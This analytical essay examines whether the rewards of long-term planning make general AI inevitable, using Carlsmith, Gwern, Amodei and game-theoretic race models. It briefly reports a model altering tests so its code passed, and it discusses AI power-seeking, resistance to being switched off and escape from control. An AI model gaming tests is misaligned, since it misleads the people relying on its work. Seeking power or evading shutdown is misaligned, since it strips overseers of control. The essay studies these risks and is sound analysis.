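# Do the rewards of long-term planning make general AI inevitable?

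## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

According to the incentive argument, companies, armed forces and governments will build general artificial intelligence (AI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as skilled people. They would do so because a machine able to plan years ahead in messy, real-world affairs would bring its owner money, military strength or political power. Some people go further and conclude that general AI is inevitable, which is a separate claim that needs more support.

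Suppose two firms make batteries for electric cars. At the first, human directors use AI assistants to forecast demand, draft contracts and check designs, then decide what to do with the results. At the second, an AI system sets a ten-year strategy and pursues it. It signs a lithium contract that loses money for three years, builds a plant before there are orders to fill it, and drops a profitable product that would have tied up engineers in year six. If the second firm pulls ahead, the first firm's directors and every other battery maker must hand their strategy to a similar system or lose the market. The same reasoning applies to two navies or two political parties. However, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare a very similar pair of firms in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* and expect the human-led one to remain competitive.

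### The terms

A general AI could draft a lease, repair a hospital's booking software and plan an advertising campaign, each about as well as a professional, without special training for any of them. A chess program can do none of this, however well it plays. The usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no settled meaning. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that some writers use it to mean a human-like ability to learn, some human-level performance, and some just "the big AI thing". Definitions also differ on whether a general AI must act on its own. Here, "general AI" refers only to breadth of ability, because if it included acting on long plans, part of the incentive argument would be true by definition.

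A route planner shows the difference between a tool AI, which only gives answers or advice, and an agent, which carries out actions itself. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes a description of Google Maps by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. A self-driving taxi can run the same calculation, but it then drives the route itself. In Karnofsky's account, both kinds of system work out which action would score highest, but only an agent carries it out.

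Agency comes in degrees. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found no consensus definition of an agent and described more agentic systems as pursuing more complex goals in more complex environments. OpenAI's paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* adds that such systems work with limited direct supervision. For example, a program that runs a travel company's bookings for a month is much more of an agent than one that books a single flight and checks twice with the traveller. A long-term planner here means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for results months or years away.

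An open-ended task, such as running a restaurant, has no fixed set of moves and no agreed test of success. The owner can change the menu, move across town, sue the landlord or close, and two partners may disagree about whether a much-loved place that barely breaks even has succeeded. Such tasks also tend to give poor feedback, or information about whether an action worked. A cook who tastes the soup gets feedback at once, but a parent who picks a school may still not know after ten years whether it was a good choice. Barak and Edelman similarly distinguish engineers and architects, who make things that other people can judge on their merits, from leaders of companies and countries, who choose strategies that nobody can assess with confidence in advance.

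Planning horizon and task length are easy to confuse. A planning horizon is how far ahead a planner looks when weighing the consequences of what it does now. It is ten seconds for a driver deciding whether to overtake and forty years for a thirty-year-old choosing a pension. Task length is how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, bases its best-known measure, the "time horizon", on task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% time horizon of two hours means that an AI agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

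A coding job that takes an engineer a week, such as moving a company's payroll system to a new database, is a long task that needs little foresight. Each repair may expose a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs, and METR gives this sort of debugging as its typical long task. But tests show within minutes whether a change worked, and almost nothing depends on what the payroll office will want in five years. Signing a ten-year lease may take only an afternoon, but the quality of the decision depends on guesses about the next decade.

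The two measures converge at the top of the scale. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* grades general AI by task length. A one-hour AGI would beat people at writing short articles or giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI would beat them at founding a startup or supervising a large project. These month-long tasks are also open-ended, so success on a month of well-specified coding does not show that a system could found a company.

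### The five premises

Stated in full, the incentive argument runs as follows.

1. Planning far ahead in open-ended tasks pays.
2. AI would do it better or more cheaply than people helped by narrower AI.
3. Doing it takes general AI.
4. Rivalry ensures that someone builds what pays.
5. Nobody can stop them.

Carlsmith makes a careful case for something close to premise 1. Carlsmith argues that predicting the results of actions and choosing accordingly is useful for selling products, running experiments and achieving political or military goals, especially in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. But Carlsmith defines planning broadly, as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The objectives need not be long-term, and a program that plans its moves in Go qualifies. The case therefore supports the value of planning in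 general, and separate evidence is needed to show that planning ten years ahead is more useful than planning ten weeks ahead.

For Premise 2 to hold, the AI strategist at the battery firm has to beat directors who already have excellent forecasting software and AI engineers. Gwern expects agents to win contests like this, partly because a person who must approve every step becomes the slowest part of the process.

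The intuition behind premise 3 is that a ten-year battery strategy draws on chemistry, law, finance and persuasion, so whatever sets the strategy must be good at all of them. Carlsmith is wary of such inferences. People have often claimed that AI would need the same abilities that humans use for a task, and Carlsmith's impression is that the record of those claims is "quite poor". Carlsmith also sketches how separate modules might do a chief executive's planning, with one generating plans, another predicting their effect on long-term earnings, and another predicting whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. Together, these modules would probably count as general AI if they could also design a vaccine trial and write a good history textbook, but if they were good only at corporate strategy, the firm would have its planner without general AI.

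Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated premises 4 and 5 plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. The belief that others would build the technology anyway also justifies Anthropic's own part in the race, which is a reason to check the claim carefully but does not make it false.

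Critics of the race often accept premise 4 and reject premise 5. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are pushing towards agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The book nonetheless calls on governments to halt the work. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Because such a ban targets planners, it might still allow a general AI that only gives advice.

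The argument needs all five of its premises to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance for the first four is about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, and they don't estimate the likelihood of general AI, which could arrive for other reasons.

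### Three strengths of "inevitable"

In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means expected unless someone acts to stop it, as weeds are in an untended garden. This claim needs premises 1 to 4 but not premise 5, so a person can believe it and still campaign for a ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that emerging technologies develop in the direction that makes money, but writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

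A stronger claim is that general AI would be hard to prevent even if many people tried. This requires that the rewards be large enough to survive taxes, prohibitions and public anger, that one country or company be able to undo the restraint of the rest by refusing to stop, and that enforcement be burdensome, which is a milder form of premise 5. Much of the public debate in late 2026 is about this claim. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Governments did conclude those treaties, so the comparison suggests that prevention would be difficult, not impossible. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reports a similar exchange from November. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models,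 and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection is about the burdens of prevention, which a government might or might not accept.

In the strongest sense, "inevitable" means impossible to prevent, so no law, treaty or control on computer chips would work. This requires premise 5 to hold without exceptions, which a larger reward cannot guarantee. The reward affects how hard people will try to build general AI, but whether they succeed against opposition also depends on who controls the chips, the factories and the police. The claim also needs a date, because a thirty-year ban could refute a prediction that general AI will be built in the 2030s without refuting a prediction that it will be built within the next thousand years.

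Writers move between these senses, sometimes within a year. In January Amodei wrote that the creation of powerful AI had been "probably inevitable" since the invention of the transistor, and he called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking companies and governments to slow the pace of improvement. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still judged a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a stop or a pause is undesirable would matter little to someone who was certain it was infeasible.

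### Where AI stands, and what came first

The systems in dispute are no longer far off. Amodei's November essay describes AI as passing human abilities "in domain after domain", and the September essay dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026, driven mainly by AI's growing part in building its successors. The best agents have exceeded the range of METR's tests, which are unreliable above sixteen hours. But those tests consist mostly of self-contained technical tasks that a computer can score, which are very different from running a battery company for ten years. METR (2026) cautions against speculating from time horizons of months or years. Its tasks involve no repeated exchanges with a person, so a "three-year" score would not show whether a system could carry out a three-year project alone or only with a manager's regular guidance.

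Broad ability and agency also arrived separately. AlphaZero and MuZero, two DeepMind programs, planned many moves ahead in games but could do nothing else. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting text. It could translate, summarise and write simple code, but Carlsmith thought it was unclear whether it planned at all. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that, outside games, the most exciting advances had come without reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Amodei judged that even the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents. Companies then used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and act over many steps.

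The first broadly capable systems came from text prediction rather than demand for long-term planners, and developers added agency afterwards. This history weakens premise 3, because some narrow systems could plan and the first broad ones planned little, though neither kind pursued a ten-year strategy in the real world. It also means that general AI could arrive even if planning far ahead pays poorly, because people will pay for software, research and answers to questions. The incentive argument better explains the next step, in which companies spent heavily to turn text predictors into agents, as Gwern had expected.

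There are four rival views in this debate. Some people think planners are too useful to leave unbuilt, since much of what people want from AI is to get things done in the world. Others think competition decides the outcome whatever people want, because anyone who holds back from building planners will lose to competitors. Sceptics reply that the future is too unpredictable for better planning to help much, so even a superhuman strategist would have little advantage over well-advised people. Others accept that planning is useful but think advisers and specialised systems can do the job, with people making the final decisions.

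## The view that planners are too useful to leave unbuilt

Two texts contain most of the reasoning behind this view. In a 2016 essay, Gwern argued that agents would beat tools at thinking as well as at acting, so anyone who insisted on tools would lose out. Carlsmith argued more cautiously in 2021 that much of the work people want from AI seems to require planning. That claim is one step in a longer argument that AI might permanently take power from humanity, but a reader can accept it without accepting the later steps.

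### What Carlsmith expects people to build

Carlsmith's claim concerns "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system acts on plans based on a model of the world. In a strategically aware system, that model covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith's rough test for this is whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

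The system must also use this knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves but models only the game of Go. A chatbot may know a great deal about power and write a fine business plan on request, yet still not qualify, because writing a plan is different from choosing actions to pursue an objective.

An APS system does not have to be a general AI, since it could be excellent at hacking but bad at law. It also does not have to be a long-term planner. It could consist of many smaller programs, or be able only to answer questions. Carlsmith kept the definition loose to include any system whose pursuit of power might be worth worrying about.

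### Usefulness, technique and accident

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate powerful kinds of work, and asks whether the automation will involve planning. It might not, since translating a letter or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require plans, and specialised systems may need them less. Some buyers may also avoid planners because they are dangerous, or because a machine that plans might deserve moral concern. Carlsmith also thought that the AI of 2021, which mostly lacked planning or strategic awareness, might indicate what would be valuable later. Companies have since turned language models into agents, which suggests that planning is valuable after all.

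Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness. Planning is useful on its own, and strategic awareness helps with anything that involves other people. A system that plans a product launch needs some idea of how rivals, regulators and customers will respond. Even a system that only gives advice may have to plan its own work. To forecast the price of cobalt, it might decide which mines to investigate, in what order, and when to stop.

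Planners might also be the cheapest systems to build. Many valuable tasks offer few examples to learn from, and Carlsmith cites designing a good railway system and being an effective chief executive. A developer might therefore train one system to pick up new tasks quickly, perhaps by making many agents compete in a simulated world, and then adapt it to railways. The finished system would plan whether or not railway design required it. Carlsmith compares this to making tables. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are "incentives" to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants them to be flammable.

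Finally, planning might appear by accident. Training a system to predict text might produce one that plans internally, because planning improves the predictions, and the developer might be unable to tell. *The Road to Wanting*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops a similar idea. It retells an experiment by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, checks inside, and comes back for the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. She did this forty times. In another colony, a wasp broke the routine after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in.

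Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution kept favouring animals like the second wasp because animals that pursue a result flexibly overcome more obstacles than those that follow a fixed routine. Similarly, they say, a driver who has memorised a list of turns can make only one journey, while one who knows the street map can plan a route between two places they have never visited. If training rewards AI systems for overcoming obstacles, it may favour planning in the same way. This is a good reason to expect some planning, but not plans that run for years, because the second wasp gets her reward the same afternoon.

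The arguments from technique and accident also give little support to the incentive argument, even if they are right, because they describe how planners could come about without anyone seeking an advantage from planning. Only the usefulness of planners links the rewards of planning to the decision to build them. Carlsmith writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if planners with strategic awareness turned out not to be uniquely useful.

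Carlsmith gives a 65% probability that building APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% probability that, if so, there will be strong incentives to build them by then. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%. The 80% includes the flammable-table kind of incentive. Carlsmith asks readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly".

The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful after all, even for tasks that seem to need them. Carlsmith distrusts claims about what a task "requires". People might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the strategy game StarCraft, but Carlsmith could not tell whether DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played it with complex and flexible strategies, was planning at all. Driving seemed to need a broad understanding of the world, but self-driving cars managed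 with little. Carlsmith's example of writing complex code is now less convincing, because today's coding agents do write out plans and follow them. Squirrels are a better example, because a squirrel that buries nuts in October benefits in January even though it may not know that winter is coming.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose one cycle of work takes one unit of time, and human review takes up a share *s* of it. If the AI's part becomes *k* times faster, the cycle shrinks to *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. The overall gain in speed is therefore

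speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the AI's part of the cycle shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*, a limit that no improvement to the AI can exceed.

| Share of the cycle spent on human review | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

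Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed, a limit that a rival with no overseer doesn't face.

The pressure to remove the reviewer also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the clerk would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, making the process 11% faster. If a new model does the assessment in 54 seconds, the clerk's minute is more than half of the total, and removing the clerk would more than double the pace.

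Human reviewers can worsen results as well as delay them. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people's main remaining job was to prepare openings. But chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine, because its rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. Owners of a chess program could therefore see when the human had become a liability, whereas a board of directors may never get such a clear signal about an AI strategist.

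Amdahl's law is also a much weaker argument for replacing people when the work they direct is slow. Suppose the directors of a battery firm spend three weeks reviewing a proposal for a plant that takes three years to build. Cutting the review would shorten the project from 159 weeks to 156, or by less than 2%. Permits and construction take up the rest of the time, and replacing the directors with a cleverer strategist wouldn't speed those up.

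A defender of Gwern could point out that a ten-year strategy contains thousands of smaller decisions, and that directors who approved each one would ruin the company. But the directors could approve the strategy and let agents handle the purchasing, scheduling and repairs within it. The firm would then want many agents with short horizons, but people would still choose its direction. The delay argument is therefore strongest for work that takes seconds or minutes and weakest for long-term planning, which is what the incentive argument is about.

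Acting too fast for human review also risks large losses. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm, to show why it can be hard for people to intervene in automated trading before the losses mount. Gwern treats such disasters as a natural result of competition, since no trading firm could stay profitable with many humans in the process. But the losses also reduce the gain from removing humans. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 reviewed decisions a year and earns $10,000 on each, or $10 million in total. Without review it could make 2,000 and earn $20 million. If one unreviewed decision in a thousand is a blunder that a reviewer would have caught, the firm should expect two blunders a year. It gains from dropping review only if the average blunder costs less than $5 million. The average blunder is likely to cost less than that in online advertising but more in running a chemical plant.

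### Agents as better learners

Gwern gives more weight to a different argument, that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, what to test and how long to think will learn more from the same effort than one that accepts whatever data people give it.

Suppose engineers know that a battery cell starts to fail somewhere within a range of 100 degrees. To locate that temperature to within one degree by testing at random, they would need on the order of 100 tests. A program that chooses each test could start in the middle of the range, discard the half that the result rules out and repeat, which takes seven tests. To locate the temperature to within a tenth of a degree, random testing takes about 1,000 tests and the program takes ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, for a simple problem, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to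 reach an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

AlphaGo is Gwern's best-known example. It reached professional level when it learned only to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the human games it had learned from. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no person in the data tried them.

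This argument is convincing about learning, but it doesn't fully support Gwern's conclusion. Many of the things Gwern counts as actions happen entirely inside the machine, such as concentrating on one part of an image, selecting training examples or adjusting the design of a neural network. A system could do all of these and then just print a recommendation. It would still be a tool AI, because a person would decide whether to act on it. The battery engineers could likewise run each test the program selected.

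The kind of practice that made AlphaGo superhuman is also hard to reproduce in a business. AlphaGo could play an enormous number of complete games and learn from who won, but no firm can try a thousand ten-year strategies and keep the best. Gwern recognises part of the difficulty. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a learner that acts at random will almost never find a long sequence that succeeds. An agent does better because it can return to a promising sequence and explore further. But it can only return if the situation repeats, and a firm cannot go back to the lithium market of 2026 to try again.

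### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. Where action doesn't help, it can behave as a tool and perform equally well. Where action does help, it can act and perform better. In symbols, if *T* is the set of things a tool can do, *A* is the larger set of things an agent can do, and *V* is the value of each to the owner, then

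max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

The inequality is correct because the best option in a larger set can't be worse than the best option in a smaller set it contains. But the agent also has to choose the best option. Gwern partly acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

Without those assumptions, having more options can make the owner poorer. Suppose the tool's best option is worth $10 million and the agent estimates its value correctly. The agent can also take a further action, which is worth $5 million. Its estimate of that action is equally likely to be $10 million too high or $10 million too low, so it expects either a gain of $15 million or a loss of $5 million. Half the time the worse action looks better and the agent takes it. The owner gets $7.5 million on average, compared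 with $10 million from the tool. This is most likely to happen in open-ended tasks, where feedback is too poor to correct the estimates.

The proof also assumes that giving a system the power to act has no drawbacks in itself. But a hospital whose AI can change prescriptions has to secure it against hackers, accept liability for its errors and persuade patients to trust it, even on days when the AI changes nothing. These burdens depend on what the system could do, so a comparison of the actions it chooses can't include them.

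An owner also cannot assume that an agent will hold back whenever it should. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that its code had to pass, although neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted this.

Both writers accept that drawbacks like these affect demand. Carlsmith expects liability, regulation, public backlash and fear of personal harm to make companies less willing to use systems that might seek power in unintended ways. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". That pressure could persist and still be too weak to get agents adopted.

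### How far ahead would useful planners look?

Suppose companies do want agents badly. An airline could still meet its need with a system that rebooks passengers after a cancelled flight and plans no further than the next day. The usefulness argument supports premise 1 only if buyers also want planners with long horizons.

Gwern's essay contains one real example in which looking further ahead helped. YouTube had chosen recommendations by predicting which video a viewer would watch next. It then adopted a system that used reinforcement learning to account for each recommendation's later effects. According to a 2019 talk by the work's lead author, this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The gain came from a longer horizon, which supports premise 1. However, YouTube could measure the effects on a huge audience, which a firm choosing a ten-year strategy can't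 do. The system could also only recommend videos, so the example counts against premise 3, the claim that planning ahead requires general AI.

Carlsmith argues briefly that people and institutions have long-term aims, so they will plausibly want AI to run factories and companies, manage scientific experiments and pursue political goals. But Carlsmith adds that systems with short-term objectives could do parts of this work, including drafting long-term plans, while people stay involved. A long-lived institution also doesn't need foresight in every job. A steelworks may operate for fifty years, but most of its managers' decisions concern this week's orders.

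Later versions of the argument often begin from the stronger claim. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in 2025, begins by claiming that people will probably build advanced AI "with long-term goals". Carlsmith's definition of an APS system deliberately leaves out long-term goals. Yudkowsky and Soares point to METR's measurements and argue that longer tasks require more initiative from an AI. Their argument is reasonable, but a long task need not involve a long planning horizon.

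A 2025 review of their book, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, noticed a similar gap. The reviewer accepts that companies want "AI employees" who act independently, and expects them to build such systems if they can, but complains that the book mostly assumes, with little argument, that nobody could soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it long-term goals. Many people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a much better ChatGPT instead. Carlsmith replied to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* and wrote that "we don’t need to build" systems that pursue long-term results and that people would be happy to see optimise extremely hard. Carlsmith therefore treats long-term planners as a choice, which doesn't contradict the 2021 report, because people often build things they don't need.

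Other critics have concentrated on whether such systems would be dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies to Carlsmith's argument by disputing the claims that AI will be hard to align and will seek power. Thorstad also mentions ways to resist most of the other steps, but doesn't challenge the step about incentives. This is weak evidence that the step is sound, since a critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one step. One of Thorstad's points about AI also applies to companies. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other things matter too. A company that would profit from a long-term planner might also have reasons not to build one, such as the law, its reputation or its directors' wish to stay in charge.

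Usefulness alone is therefore a strong reason to build agents, but a weaker reason to build planners that look years ahead. Carlsmith cites competitive pressure as the reason people might hand over their long-term aims more and more completely.

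## The view that competition decides, whatever people want

Competition could bring long-term planners into use even if almost nobody wanted them. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Companies kept developing AI anyway. People who hold the competitive view are not surprised, because they think a technology spreads when it helps its users beat their rivals, whether or not anyone likes it.

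### Dafoe's mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave this idea a general form in 2015 and called it "military–economic adaptationism". Societies adopt different technologies and organise themselves differently, for reasons that may include religion, politics or chance. Some of those choices give them an advantage in military and economic competition. Societies that chose otherwise either copy the winners or lose land, wealth and influence to them. Eventually, the surviving societies resemble each other in whatever helps them compete, even if most of their members would have preferred something else.

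Nineteenth-century armies went through something like this. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with the help of conscription, railways and a general staff that drew up war plans in peacetime. France introduced universal conscription in 1872 and Russia in 1874, and Japan set up a general staff in 1878. These countries could see that fighting in the old way was dangerous without admiring Prussian society.

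Older forms of technological determinism gave machines a larger role. Marx wrote that the hand-mill produced feudal society and the steam-mill produced industrial capitalism. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in a 1967 article, reprinted in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), that technologies appear in a roughly fixed order and that each one needs a particular kind of workforce. But he thought this applied mainly to the capitalist era, when markets had freed technical change and institutions for controlling it were still weak. Historians who study where technologies come from mostly reject determinism. According to the description of Smith's volume, they see technologies as "social products, susceptible to democratic controls".

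Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending on the scale of analysis. A historian of one factory will find owners, engineers and unions arguing over which machine to install, and any of them might have won. Over a century and a whole continent, those arguments matter less, because many of the factories where people chose badly have closed. Similarly, even if competition made general AI very likely by 2200, one government or a handful of companies might still decide whether it arrives in the 2030s.

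The mechanism also depends on how intense the competition is. A country with a strong, hostile neighbour has to copy that neighbour's weapons quickly, while a country surrounded by ocean can wait. Dafoe included this condition when defending determinism in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To the old objection that technology merely opens a door, Dafoe replied that "it’s military economic competition that forces us through". Where that competition is weak, people can choose not to adopt the technology.

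Firms also compete under laws, while countries mostly don't. If a government enforces a ban on a profitable practice, no domestic firm can use that practice to ruin competitors that comply. The competitive view is therefore strongest for rivalry between states. Its strength for rivalry between companies depends on what governments allow.

Two criticisms concern how people use the theory. The political theorist Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to human society at some level of abstraction, but denies that social scientists must therefore change their methods substantially. People cannot work out which technology will make a society fit just from knowing that the fittest societies survive. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as an antidemocratic way of thinking and asks how people come to hold it. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape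 history need an accurate idea of what they can change. The belief could be bad for democracy and still be true, but Dotson's point is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting it.

### Build or hold back

Game theory can show when rivals would build something that both would rather do without. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to build an advanced AI system or hold back. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

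| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding. The same is true for B, so each country does better to build whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help by itself, because each country would gain by breaking it.

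Now suppose the system endangers its owner, so that a country building alone gets 2 instead of 4. A now prefers to hold if B holds, but still prefers to build if B builds. It is stable for both to hold or for both to build, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and think it describes the race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

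How much A needs to trust B depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, holding is worth 3*p* to A and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should hold if *p* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone builder, 1 each if both build and 0 for a lone holder. With these, A should hold if *p* is above one ninth, so inspections could be useful without being perfect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which would lower *p* for everyone.

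### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue for the lower payoff from the same assumptions that are used to justify racing. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Another is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But a rival that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system is ready. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens,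 so a race meant to protect American democracy could end it even if the United States won.

These dangers don't always make it rational to hold back. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. The United States then builds, because building is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the risk of holding back to below 10% would reverse the decision.

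Such an agreement would depend on inspection. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see and that inspectors could tell apart from civilian AI. They are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in general, since its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. Their argument is therefore weaker for general AI, which a country could spread through its economy without a decisive moment. Even superintelligence projects may be hard to tell apart from civilian AI. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that leading AI companies serve customers and train stronger models on the same chips.

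*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. It argues that the race continues because a catastrophe would harm everyone, so the harm appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out when a player compares its options. In the build-or-hold game, this is true only when the other country builds. Suppose both countries lose 2 from their original payoffs if either of them builds. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding, so A still builds. If B holds, A gets 2 by building and 3 by holding, because holding now avoids the danger altogether. The shared danger therefore gives each country a reason to hold back, but only if the other does too.

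### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

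Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cost is an extra risk of *ε*/*n*, because the team wins one time in *n*. Gain and cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so

risk of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. Knowledge makes matters worse for two fully hostile teams. If they learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. But every team in the model races, so it can show how dangerous a race would be and not whether there has to be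 one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to make it safe. If the states are equally capable, are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and expect the winner to take everything, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A state would pause against a racing rival only if the harm reached about 8.9 times that value. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the threshold for a mutual pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

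Anyone who takes human extinction seriously as a possible result would put the cost far above 1.6. But governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They think rising concern among experts, officials and the public is creating more room for one.

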